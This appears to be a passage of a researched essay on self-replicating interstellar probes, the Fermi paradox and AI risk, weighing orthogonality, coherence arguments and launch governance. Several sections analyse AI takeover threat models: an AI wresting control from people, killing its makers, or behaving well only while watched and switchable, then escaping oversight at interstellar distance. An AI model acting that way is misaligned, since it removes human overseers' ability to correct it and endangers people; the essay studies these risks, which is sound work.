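Freitas's probe needed little intelligence. Hein and Baxter's estimate for one with the computing power of a human brain, or about 10²⁰ operations a second, comes to 260 tons in the 2050s:

| Part | Mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Computer | 40 |
| Solar cells | 100 |
| Radiators | 100 |
| Everything else | 20 |

The computer makes up less than a sixth of the total mass. A brain runs on about 25 watts, but Hein and Baxter expected an equivalent computer to need up to hundreds of megawatts. In space it can shed heat only by radiating it, which requires huge panels. A more efficient computer would therefore shrink almost the whole probe. They thought the payload might weigh only about a kilogram by 2090 if the trends of 2018 continued.

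The 260 tons does not include mines, factories or engines. Accelerating that mass to 0.1c would take about a fifth of the energy the world now uses in a year, even with a perfect launcher. The probe also has to stop. If it brakes with a rocket whose exhaust leaves at an effective speed *w*, the relativistic rocket equation gives the mass it must have before braking:

mass before braking / mass after braking = ((1 + *v*/*c*) / (1 − *v*/*c*))^(*c*/2*w*)

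A good fusion rocket might have an effective exhaust speed of about 0.084c. To stop from 0.1c, it would need a starting mass 3.3 times its final mass, or about 860 tons for this probe. Stopping from 0.8c would require about 450,000 times the final mass, which is why proposals for very fast probes depend on a tiny payload.

### Reaching other galaxies

*Eternity in six hours* (2013) is the most ambitious of these proposals. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what a civilisation could do if it could copy anything found in nature and automate any task. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and put more solar collectors into orbit around the Sun, which beam back power for more mining. On their assumptions, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing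 most of its mass in the last four.

The collectors would power electromagnetic launchers, so the probes would carry fuel only for braking. Each probe would fly directly to another galaxy and repeat the process there. The last two columns of the table below show how long the collectors would take to gather enough solar energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy.

| Braking rocket | Speed | Galaxies in reach | Time for 30-gram replicators | Time for 500-ton replicators |
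|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg took the 500-ton figure from Freitas's design and based the 30-gram figure on living things. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil, with air and water around it. The replicator would have to extract everything it needed from bare rock, and no one has a design for a 30-gram machine that could do this.

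They considered dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. At 0.99c, a grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They therefore proposed sending 40 probes to each galaxy, expecting one to arrive. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Sandberg added that with 500-ton replicators, the launches would take a billion years if the fusion rocket were 45% less efficient than they had assumed.

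Dust is a worse problem inside our Galaxy, where it can be a few million times denser than in the space between galaxies. Sandberg estimated that an unshielded fast probe might travel only about 3,300 light-years before a dangerous collision. Nobody has measured how common the larger grains are. Flying at less than 0.1c would greatly reduce the danger, as would good shielding. A probe might save fuel by braking with a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars.

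Sending probes directly to their targets would also help preserve their goal, because it would take fewer generations of copying. Armstrong and Sandberg expect such probes to reach nearly every star in two or three generations, compared with the 37 doublings needed if each probe makes only one copy at a time. If each generation had a 1% chance of an inherited shift in the goal, about 3% of probes would have a changed goal in their ancestry after three generations, compared with 31% after 37. A lone probe launched by humans would not have the industry for this approach, at least when it first arrived.

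### The missing step

Most of these technologies exist only as calculations or small demonstrations. Railguns can launch objects at a few kilometres a second, but 0.1c is 30,000 kilometres a second. Engineers have demonstrated laser propulsion on a small scale, and Breakthrough Starshot proposes using it to send very light probes past the nearest stars, but these probes could not stop or mine anything.

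The largest missing capability is still full self-replication from raw material, since existing replicators only assemble prefabricated parts. A complete replicator would also have to make the parts of its own furnaces and tools. Microchips are especially difficult because they require extremely pure materials and precise equipment. Some engineers therefore propose starting with probes that build their own structure but bring their chips from home.

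Alex Ellery thinks we will soon be able to build self-replicating probes. In *Self-Replicating Probes Are Imminent* (Ellery, 2022), he reports that his group has 3D-printed electric motors and found a way to print the circuitry of a neural network. Both would use materials that should be available in every star system, and he expects to be able to print entire robots from such materials. He also thinks self-replication may arrive before interstellar propulsion, which he expects to be practical within half a century.

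Starting with the motor makes sense because nearly every machine that digs, crushes or assembles needs one. But his group has not built a machine that makes its own motors from rock, or a printer that can print another printer. Calling self-replicating machines "imminent" is a forecast that many such steps will soon be combined. Even a replicator that can make 99% of its parts can't reproduce without a supply of the other 1%.

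### How many probes should be here?

If self-replicating probes are possible, other civilisations may have built them already. Wiley estimated how many should have reached the solar system by multiplying four numbers:

probes here = societies × share that send probes × missions per society × share of the Galaxy each mission reaches

Wiley assumed that the Galaxy has had between 100,000 and 10 billion societies, counting colonies separately. He also assumed that at least a tenth of them send probes, on one to ten missions each, and that each mission reaches at least a hundredth of the Galaxy. These assumptions imply that between 100 and 100 billion probes are in our solar system now. Wiley calls this absurd, which is his point, but the number of societies is a guess, and if ours is the only one, we can learn nothing about aliens from the estimate.

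In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping extends the argument to the whole universe, using a model with only three inputs. The spawn rate λ is how often a galaxy produces a "seed", meaning any technology that spreads itself without limit. The speed *u* is how fast a seed spreads, and the start time is the earliest that any seed could appear. Each seed spreads outward in a growing sphere, and galaxies inside the sphere become "infected", meaning they no longer produce observers.

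Kipping works out *X*, the average number of seeds that arose early enough and close enough to have reached a typical galaxy by now. If seeds appear at random, the chance that there were none is e^(−*X*), so the infected fraction of the universe is:

*f* = 1 − e^(−*X*)

In a universe that was not expanding, *X* after a time *T* would be:

*X* = λ*T* + (π/3) × *n* × λ × *u*³ × *T*⁴

Here *n* is the number of galaxies in a unit of volume. The λ*T* counts seeds from the galaxy itself, and the rest of the formula counts seeds from other galaxies. The volume that a seed can reach grows as the cube of the time since it appeared, and more seeds keep appearing, which is why the time is raised to the fourth power. Kipping's full calculation allows for the expansion of space. It gives these spawn rates for a universe that is half infected today:

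| Speed | Earliest seeds, after the Big Bang | Seeds needed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per million galaxies |
| Near c | 4.5 billion years | 1 per billion galaxies |

The 4.5 billion years is the age of the Earth, which is how long it took for a technological species to appear here. The more cautious start time adds 2.8 billion years for the first rocky planets to form. Probes that travel ten times as fast reach a thousand times the volume, so a thousandth as many seeds are enough. One seed per million galaxies is about one per 100 quadrillion stars.

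Half of all galaxies are infected when *X* is 0.69. Ten times as many seeds would raise *X* to 6.9 and infect 99.9% of galaxies, while a tenth of the original number would infect only about 7%. Most possible spawn rates therefore lead to a universe where either almost no galaxies or almost all of them are infected.

Kipping kept the model simple so that critics could not dismiss it over one complicated assumption. It still assumes that an infection never stops, slows down or dies out, and that it can cross the space between galaxies. A paperclip maximiser that could build reliable copies would count as a seed, but a survey probe with a bounded goal would not, and neither would Kowald's line of probes, which wears out after 45 generations.

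### Perhaps nobody was there

The simplest explanation is that technological life is extremely rare. The tiny spawn rate this implies may not need a special explanation, although Kipping compares it to physical constants that seem finely tuned for life. Nobody knows the real odds, but suppose for illustration that producing a seed takes six independent steps, such as the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of happening around a given star. One star in a billion billion would then produce a seed, which is a tenth of the rate needed to half-fill the universe at 0.1c.

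Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the rarity of life is harder to believe as an explanation for why we see no probes once other galaxies are counted. Life would have to be rare enough to explain why no probes have come from any galaxy within reach, not just ours. Probes travelling at 0.5c could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. At 0.99c, with a start five billion years ago, the number is 388 million.

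### Perhaps nobody builds them

Sagan and Newman expected wise civilisations not to build self-replicating probes. They calculated that runaway probes could consume the Galaxy in about 150 generations, leaving some 10⁴⁷ machines to cannibalise one another. They also suggested that probes might deliberately avoid the solar system because intelligent life was evolving here, or that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down replicators.

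Restraint can explain the silence only if almost everyone practises it. If 10,000 civilisations each had a 99.9% chance of never building a replicator, the chance that all of them refrained would be about 1 in 22,000. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues call this kind of explanation a "monocultural fallacy", because it requires every civilisation to behave alike. Every faction within each civilisation would also have to refrain.

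If dust, radiation or accumulated wear always defeats interstellar probes, it would stop everyone's, whatever their values. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams objects that nobody knows whether any real device could survive interstellar flight and keep making good copies, and that merely asserting that a sufficiently advanced one could doesn't settle the matter. Armstrong and Sandberg know of no theoretical reason for such a limit, but they have no working replicator to show that there isn't one.

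### Perhaps they missed us

Probes might also have spread without reaching every star. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled interstellar settlement using percolation theory, which describes how a liquid seeps through a porous material. In his model, a settlement can reach only nearby stars and some settlements never send out ships, so the spread leaves gaps.

If each star has six neighbours within range and a third of settlements send ships on, about 9% of stars would have six neighbours that never send ships, so nobody would ever visit them. Larger gaps would add to the total. Jonathan Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2019) later modelled moving stars and settlements that die out, and also found that the Earth could lie in an unvisited region between groups of settled worlds.

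This explanation works much better for settlers than for a paperclip maximiser, which would not stay at home for comfort or skip a star because of its climate. If 99% of probes sent copies to all six neighbouring stars, the chance that all six of a star's neighbours failed to do so would be one in a trillion, so we would expect fewer than one such star among the Galaxy's few hundred billion. Ellery similarly argues that a replicating probe explores systematically and needs only raw material. A short range or frequent breakdowns could still leave gaps. Predator probes might also slow the spread, but in the models they either leave many of the original probes working or replace them with their own replicators.

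### Perhaps they are hiding

Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation could take over the universe discreetly with only slightly more effort than it would need to do so openly. A few collectors around a dozen stars could power probes to every star in the Galaxy, and astronomers on Earth would be unlikely to notice.

The economist Wim Naudé discusses one possible motive in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under the "dark forest" hypothesis, from a novel by Liu Cixin, civilisations can't be sure of each other's intentions, so the safe policy is to stay silent and destroy anyone they discover. Naudé presents this as a game in which a strike protects the attacker and has no drawbacks, though he accepts that a real strike might reveal the attacker's position.

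Small, quiet probes could already be in the solar system. Ellery suggests looking for unusual isotope ratios on the Moon, left by nuclear reactors that probes had built there, and for artefacts buried with asteroid material. He expects traces of mining on the asteroids themselves to be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. We therefore can't yet rule out quiet survey probes in the solar system, although we can rule out a paperclip maximiser, because it would have had no reason to spare the Moon or humanity.

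### Why our own survival is weak evidence

In one hypothetical universe, nobody ever builds a probe, while in another, probes that destroy every planet they reach have filled 99.9% of galaxies. A randomly chosen galaxy is a thousand times more likely to be free of probes in the first universe, so the absence of probes around us looks like strong evidence that we live in that one.

But in both universes, observers live only in places the probes have not reached, rather than in randomly chosen galaxies. They are certain to find no probes at home, so we can't tell from the absence of probes here which universe we live in. Kipping reaches this conclusion using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist.

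A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to universes that contain more observers. Kipping supposes that observers arise in proportion to the spawn rate, but survive only in uninfected galaxies. Their number is then proportional to:

*X* × e^(−*X*)

This is largest when *X* is 1 and 63% of the universe is infected. Such a universe gets about 37 times the weight of one that is 1% infected, where few observers arise, and about 53 times the weight of one that is 99.9% infected, where observers have few places left to live. Under this rule, our existence is therefore a hint that destructive probes are out there. This inference assumes that civilisations and seeds become more common together, and philosophers have not settled which rule is right.

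The selection effect applies only to probes that remove observers. A harmless survey probe would leave people alive to find it, so if searches ever confirm its absence, that would be ordinary evidence that few such probes exist.

The effect also doesn't explain why distant galaxies look natural, since astronomers could be safe here and still see a galaxy that machines had rebuilt. One sign of rebuilding would be Dyson spheres, clouds of solar collectors around stars, which would glow in infrared. Ellery reports that several searches of infrared surveys have found none, and that nobody has seen a galaxy full of them.

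How much this tells us depends on how fast the machines travel. If they start from a distance *d* and come towards us at speed *v*, the time between our first chance to see them and their arrival is:

warning = *d*/*v* − *d*/*c*

If probes began spreading from a point one billion light-years away, and we ignore the expansion of space, light from their launch would reach us nine billion years before they did at 0.1c, but only about ten million years before at 0.99c. A slow, visible expansion should be easy to spot, so a natural-looking sky is fairly good evidence against one nearby. An expansion at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon after its first light, and few observers would live in the short period when they could see it coming.

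In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues proposed a model in which "grabby aliens" expand quickly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Humans could then appear only in a region that such aliens had not yet reached, which would explain why we arrived so early in the life of the universe. The model assumes that evolution has to pass several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce a species like ours, an idea that Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged in 2025. Kipping's simpler model does not make this assumption, but it does not explain our early arrival.

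### Does AI destroy everyone first?

Hanson also named the Great Filter, which is whatever stops dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. If the filter is early, such as the origin of life, humanity may already be past it, but if it is late, something tends to destroy civilisations at about our stage.

Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, proposed in 2024 that the filter is AI. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) sets out his argument that AI develops much faster than spaceflight, so a civilisation acquires superintelligence or AI-controlled weapons while it still lives on one planet. A war or a hostile AI then destroys it. Garrett suggests that civilisations capable of communicating may last only 100 to 200 years.

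Suppose a new civilisation arises in the Galaxy every 50 years and lasts 200. Only about four would exist at any time, probably thousands of light-years apart, which would explain why radio telescopes have detected no signals. Over five billion years, however, 100 million would have come and gone. If just one in a million left behind an AI that spread between the stars, the Galaxy would have seen 100 waves of probes.

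An AI that kills its makers does not by itself explain why we see no probes. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) describes an expansion at nearly the speed of light, with tiny self-reproducing machine intelligences as the likely colonists. An AI that had replaced its makers could spread this way at least as well as one that obeyed them. Armstrong and Sandberg add that, to explain the absence, disaster would have to strike every civilisation before its first launch, even though probes could follow dangerous technologies by only a few decades.

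Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. Because we see no sign of one, he infers that such civilisations are extremely rare or do not exist. His filter must therefore stop the AI as well as its makers. That could happen if a nuclear war wrecked the power stations and chip factories, or if a badly designed AI killed its makers before it could maintain itself. An AI might also survive but have no interest in other stars.

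### What the silence says about an AI's goals

Suppose that AIs have taken over *n* worlds from which probes could have reached us by now, and that a share *q* of those AIs had goals that made them expand. If they act independently, the chance that none has arrived is about:

P(silence) = e^(−*qn*)

With a thousand takeovers, even a *q* of 0.3% would leave only a 5% chance of silence. If we knew that a thousand takeovers had happened, we could conclude that expansive goals are rare among such AIs, or that expansion usually fails. But if no AI has ever taken over a world within reach, we would still see nothing even if *q* were 100%. Silence therefore limits only the product of *q* and the number of takeovers, and the selection effect weakens even that limit for probes that would have killed us.

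The silence is also weak evidence about whether AIs tend to have bad goals. A civilisation that built an AI with excellent values might spread just as far, to give its descendants room to live. Whatever explains the silence has stopped or hidden these civilisations too, so it gives no particular reassurance about misaligned AI.

The absence of visible probes is weakest as evidence about AIs that stay on their home planets. An AI that wanted only to count the sand on one island could destroy its makers and never launch a probe. This could have happened on many worlds without our noticing, because it would be hard with today's telescopes to tell those planets from ones where nobody had ever lived.

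## Is this a realistic concern?

Humans would have to lose control of an AI on Earth before it could launch a probe, so the AI-launched case is about as realistic as that loss of control. A human-launched probe that could do serious damage is beyond today's engineering, and people could decide not to build it. Sceptics doubt both cases, and their most interesting objections concern the paperclip maximiser rather than the spacecraft.

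### Would it see that the goal was foolish?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that the usual argument for AI risk relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". When people warn that a superintelligence would escape our control, they imagine a mind with all our abilities and more, but when they say it could have any goal, they mean by intelligence only skill at finding means to a given end. A human can step back from a goal. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may let the child win or leave the game to deal with something more important. A machine with all our abilities and more should be able to do the same.

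Müller and Cannon question whether skill at finding means is dangerous enough by itself. Go programs are already superhuman in this sense, but they threaten nobody because their calculations cover only the game. A dangerous program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program capable of that wider view would never consider whether some things matter more than winning at Go. This objection fits an interstellar probe well, because building a factory from unfamiliar ores requires reasoning about much more than a narrow problem like Go.

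The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which distinguishes being able to consider a thought from having to accept it. A superintelligence could consider whether the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to believe so. It could also ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, but it would judge the answer by its present goal, and so would nearly always keep that goal.

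He allows exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. On the two classical theories of rational choice, an intelligent maximiser should agree, because giving up its goal would yield more paperclips.

Häggström argues that an AI's intelligence would protect us only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: an objectively correct morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any agent that discovers it will act on it. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out, and he admits that his argument is slightly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. Even if all three claims are true, the result might not be good for people. If the correct morality requires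 maximising pleasure, an AI that follows it might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Finnveden and colleagues raise a similar possibility in *AGI and Lock-In*. They think institutions willing to pursue philosophy might all end up behaving in much the same way, in which case only those that avoided it could keep an arbitrary goal for ever. Builders who kept a probe away from unsettling ideas would therefore help to prevent goal drift, but they would also remove any chance that the probe would reason its way out of a bad goal.

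Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because they accept that a very capable AI without general intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. A survey probe that was good at mining but never reconsidered its goal of raising its data count would fit that description.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk prove that an intelligent AI with a terrible goal is possible, then write as if they had shown that one is likely. The likelihood depends on how people build AIs, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

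### Does a capable AI have to maximise something?

Today's language models do not use a formula that scores every outcome, so the paperclip maximiser may be a poor model of real AI. The traditional reply is that a capable AI would come to behave as if it had such a formula, because anything else would be wasteful.

Suppose a probe prefers carrying a camera to carrying a radar, a radar to a drill, and a drill to a camera, and will use a kilogram of fuel to swap any instrument for one it prefers. If it starts with the drill, it swaps to the radar, then the camera, then back to the drill, and has lost three kilograms of fuel for nothing. Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. They rely on theorems such as one by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which proves that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility whenever its preferences satisfy four axioms:

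- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third option instead.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

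Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that humans might be unable to spot inconsistencies in a much smarter machine's preferences, so it may make sense to treat them as consistent.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem proves the conclusion people draw, that an agent which does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A dominated strategy is worse in some way than an available alternative and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that satisfy its axioms but doesn't show that other agents will lose anything.

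Completeness is the easiest axiom to give up. Suppose a probe has no preference between ten hours of mapping a moon and a session of listening for signals. It still has no preference if the mapping is extended to eleven hours, although it prefers eleven hours of mapping to ten. It therefore isn't indifferent between mapping and listening, because if it were, the extra hour would make it prefer mapping. The probe could also lose out here, by trading eleven hours of mapping for the listening session and then trading that for ten hours of mapping. It can avoid this loss by following a simple rule that Thornley suggests, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. His design for an agent that accepts shutdown depends on gaps in preference like this one.

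Critics replied that the title is wrong because the theorems are real and do bear on coherent agents. Thornley says he is using the term as earlier writers did. The dispute is partly about what the term means, but some defenders also cite other results that they think show a system either acts like a maximiser or wastes resources.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes a middle position that seems about right. Coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI must be coherent or pursue goals, but they suggest some pressure in that direction for an AI that is already somewhat goal-directed, because such an AI has a reason to stop if it notices that it keeps returning to where it started.

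AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with the further objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches is a perfect maximiser if its utility function ranks those exact twitches highest. So even a proof that every advanced AI maximises expected utility would not show that such an AI would take moons apart. It would have a reason to do so only if its utility depended on something like the number of paperclips, which it could increase with more matter.

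This makes it less likely that intelligence naturally leads to a pure paperclip maximiser. But the concern about the survey probe doesn't depend on such a theorem, because its engineers told it to maximise a count. A probe could also do great damage without maximising anything, if it aimed for a very large amount of data.

### Goals nobody chose

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case mainly on how companies train AI. Developers grow a modern AI rather than write it, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and they understand little about what those numbers do. The AI may therefore end up with goals that nobody chose, as in Yudkowsky's reading of the paperclip story. The book compares this to the human taste for sweetness, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food but which people now satisfy with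 sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence with similarly strange goals to use up the Earth and then send probes to other stars, because more matter and energy would serve those goals too.

The experiments on goal misgeneralisation support the first half of this argument on a small scale, but they don't show how far a superintelligence's goals would be from human ones. The Alignment Forum entry on squiggle maximisers says human values are unlikely to emerge spontaneously from a generic optimisation process, and that small deviations could lose most of what people care about. But the training of today's models differs from a generic process because it starts from an enormous amount of human writing. The models learn a good deal about human values from it, even if they don't always act on them.

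Whether an AI would want distant matter depends on its goals, as philosophers who question instrumental convergence have argued. An AI with many goals would want it if it served even one of them and no other goal outweighed that one, which is a fairly easy condition to meet. But an AI that also cared a little about leaving other worlds alone might still not expand to them.

### Wouldn't the Earth be in trouble first?

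Worrying about an interstellar probe launched by an AI is almost beside the point, because an AI that could build a starship could also do enormous harm on Earth. By the time the probe left, people would already have lost control of the Earth, and they would have needed to prevent that whether or not the AI was interested in space.

The probe would still extend the damage to places that someone else might have used. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that human extinction would not necessarily leave our region of space empty. He thinks that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If no intelligent life evolved here again, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at about 50%. An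 expanding AI could prevent either outcome.

MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would go on building a civilisation of its own. He points out that to regret this for more than humanity's sake, one has to judge the AI's civilisation to be worse than the alternatives. That judgement is easy to make about a civilisation of paperclip factories, but harder about one built by an AI with richer interests.

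The objection is much weaker against a human-launched probe. An AI may behave well on Earth partly because people watch it and can switch it off, but radio signals to or from a probe at another star would take years to arrive. The probe would also face no opposition there. An AI would have to outwit governments, companies and rival AIs to take over the Earth, but it would only have to be good at mining to take apart an uninhabited moon. So a probe could wreck the place it was sent to study even if its AI was too weak to threaten anyone on Earth.

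Tests within the solar system would probably give some warning. People would want to run self-replicating factories on the Moon or an asteroid before sending one to another star, and they might notice a badly chosen goal there, where a correction takes seconds or minutes to arrive. But these tests would miss a fault that appeared only in conditions found nowhere in the solar system.

### Too small to matter?

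The first craft to reach another star will probably be a tiny probe that flies past and takes pictures. It would have no way to stop, dig or build, so it could do little harm even if it had a terrible goal. If an early craft could do more, people might still be able to overtake it. Jordan Stone concedes this in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose a craft leaves for Alpha Centauri at 0.01c and takes 440 years. A later one travelling at 0.1c would take only 44 years, so it could leave nearly 396 years after the first and still arrive before it. It could then wait for the older craft and send it better software or an order to stop.

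This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the first launch is a point of no return. It offers much less protection once probes fly at a large fraction of the speed of light, because later, faster probes could gain little on them.

Even a small probe could be dangerous. MacAskill, like Armstrong and Sandberg, thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output could send small spacecraft to every galaxy within reach. Nobody has designed such a craft, but he suggests that each could carry an AI and microscopic robots, which would build up industry on arrival and make radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A probe that can build a large receiver can download a more capable AI than the one it carried. Its launch weight is therefore a poor guide to what it could eventually do, and safety depends on whether it can build things.

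### AI could bring the decision forward

Starflight looks far off if engineering continues at its present pace. In 2025, Stone quoted forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that put the first interstellar mission around 2248, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2116. The same year, MacAskill quoted Metaculus forecasts that put the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2045 at 77%. These forecasts are consistent only if such an AI does little to speed up starflight, or if people choose to wait.

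Forethought's researchers expect AI to speed up industry a great deal. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. With today's physical technology but plentiful AI to do the thinking, robots that build robots might double in number in about a year. The researcher interviewed in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* reaches a similar figure using economists' input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He uses them to work out how fast the economy could reproduce itself if labour were free.

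Industry that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but if it doubles every six years, the same growth takes sixty. A reader of *The industrial explosion* thinks the energy involved would prevent a fully automated factory running on solar panels from doubling as fast as the analysis allows.

These estimates describe an economy with all the Earth's mines, ports and chip factories. A self-replicating probe would have to do the same work with equipment that fits on a spacecraft, which is harder. Rapid growth would therefore produce powerful launchers before a compact replicator, unless AI also did the research needed to miniaturise one. Still, governments that expect to have centuries to write rules for interstellar launches might have only decades.

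### One bad launch

Stone's main argument is about numbers. A galaxy full of settled star systems would be hard to destroy by accident, but each system could deliberately or carelessly release something that threatens all the others. His list includes self-replicating machines, which he considers certainly possible and 75% likely to be able to end a galactic civilisation. If each of *n* systems independently has a chance *p* of causing such a disaster in a given period, the chance of at least one is:

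P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

However small *p* is, the result approaches 1 as the number of systems or periods grows. Stone concludes that disaster is practically inevitable without extremely good government.

The formula is correct, but calling the outcome "inevitable" also assumes that the risk does not keep shrinking. If a civilisation faces a 1% risk in its first century and halves the risk every century after that, its total risk over all time stays below 2%. With more systems, the risk per system would have to fall faster than their number grew. The systems might not be independent either. If they all used the same well-tested probe design, they would mostly succeed or fail together.

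Whether one bad launch is enough also depends on whether anyone can contain it. Stone expects attack to be easier than defence between stars. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that any single actor could stay dominant, given constant damage from radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data over planetary distances. If defence is easier, a runaway probe could not conquer settled systems, but it could still take every unclaimed one it reached first. People might then be unable to remove it, because it would have the defender's advantage. An early mistake could therefore last a very long time whether attack or defence is easier.

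### Who should be allowed to launch?

Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to prevent such disasters. He argues that a governing system would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every route to a galactic disaster or to astronomical suffering, watch all activity that could lead to one, and have the power to stop it. It would have to bring any new alien civilisations into the arrangement too. He notes that these requirements come close to describing God, and suspects that only a superintelligence could meet them.

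Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a version of this, based on an idea from the space supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That scenario recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

Punishing wrongdoers afterwards would not work between galaxies, because neighbours might take millions of years to learn of an attack and would each prefer to leave the response to someone else. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an AI that would remain more powerful than anything else in the new colony. It would enforce a short list of rules against seizing other people's resources, creating astronomical suffering or endangering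 the universe, and it would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would also accept updates from legitimate authorities at home.

An obvious difficulty is that the nightwatchman would itself be a very powerful AI. It would have been given its goal on Earth and would be far from anyone who could correct it. If that goal were wrong, the AI would already control the colony. Forethought acknowledges that a bug in identical nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once. Using different designs would avoid this, but would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought also worries about locking in bad rules and about the surveillance involved. It says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only its narrow code, and nobody can give such guarantees today.

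In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes more modest steps, such as delaying widespread settlement of space, restricting grabs for its resources, and perhaps requiring several countries to approve any claim. Governments could make agreements now that take effect only if AI begins to improve explosively or the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. He writes that such ideas could be popular but that policymakers don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they consider rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely.

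*Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that ungoverned settlement could make later agreement among all of humanity much harder. It also says that delay would probably not be enough, since companies want profits and governments fear falling behind their rivals. A conditional agreement seems the most practical place to start, because it would require little of anyone unless the situation changed. Interstellar launches are also easier to regulate than AI software in one respect, because accelerating a large probe takes so much energy that it would be hard to hide.

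### What each case would need

The two kinds of probe need different things to go wrong.

| Condition | Human-launched probe | AI-launched probe |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes control from people | Not needed | Needed |
| Interstellar flight and building from raw material both work | Needed | Needed |
| Someone chooses to launch a probe that can build | Needed | Likely if distant matter serves the AI's goal |
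| The probe has a goal that people would reject | Needed | Almost certain once such an AI has taken control |
| More matter serves that goal | Needed | Needed |
| Orders and built-in limits fail to stop it | Needed | People have already lost the power to stop it |
| The goal survives the journey | Needed if the harm is to last or spread | Needed, and the AI may not launch if it doubts this |

The engineering condition is largely independent of the conditions about goals. If dust or worn machinery stops every interstellar replicator, neither kind of probe can spread, whatever its goal. Whether a goal lasts is also fairly separate from whether it was right to begin with, since error correction protects good and bad goals equally.

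Other conditions are linked. For a human-launched probe, poor methods for shaping an AI's goals would make both a wrong goal and a failed correction more likely. They would also make a launch less likely, because people who know their methods are poor have a reason to wait. But a race between countries or companies could lead them to launch anyway, as could tests that made a flawed probe look safe. Multiplying separate guesses for each row would ignore these links.

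On present evidence, the risk from human-launched probes calls for care in designing future missions but gives no reason to fear any craft now being planned. People could avoid most of the danger by sending probes that can't build or copy themselves. The danger would become more pressing if AI made self-replicating industry cheap before people had agreed who may launch it.

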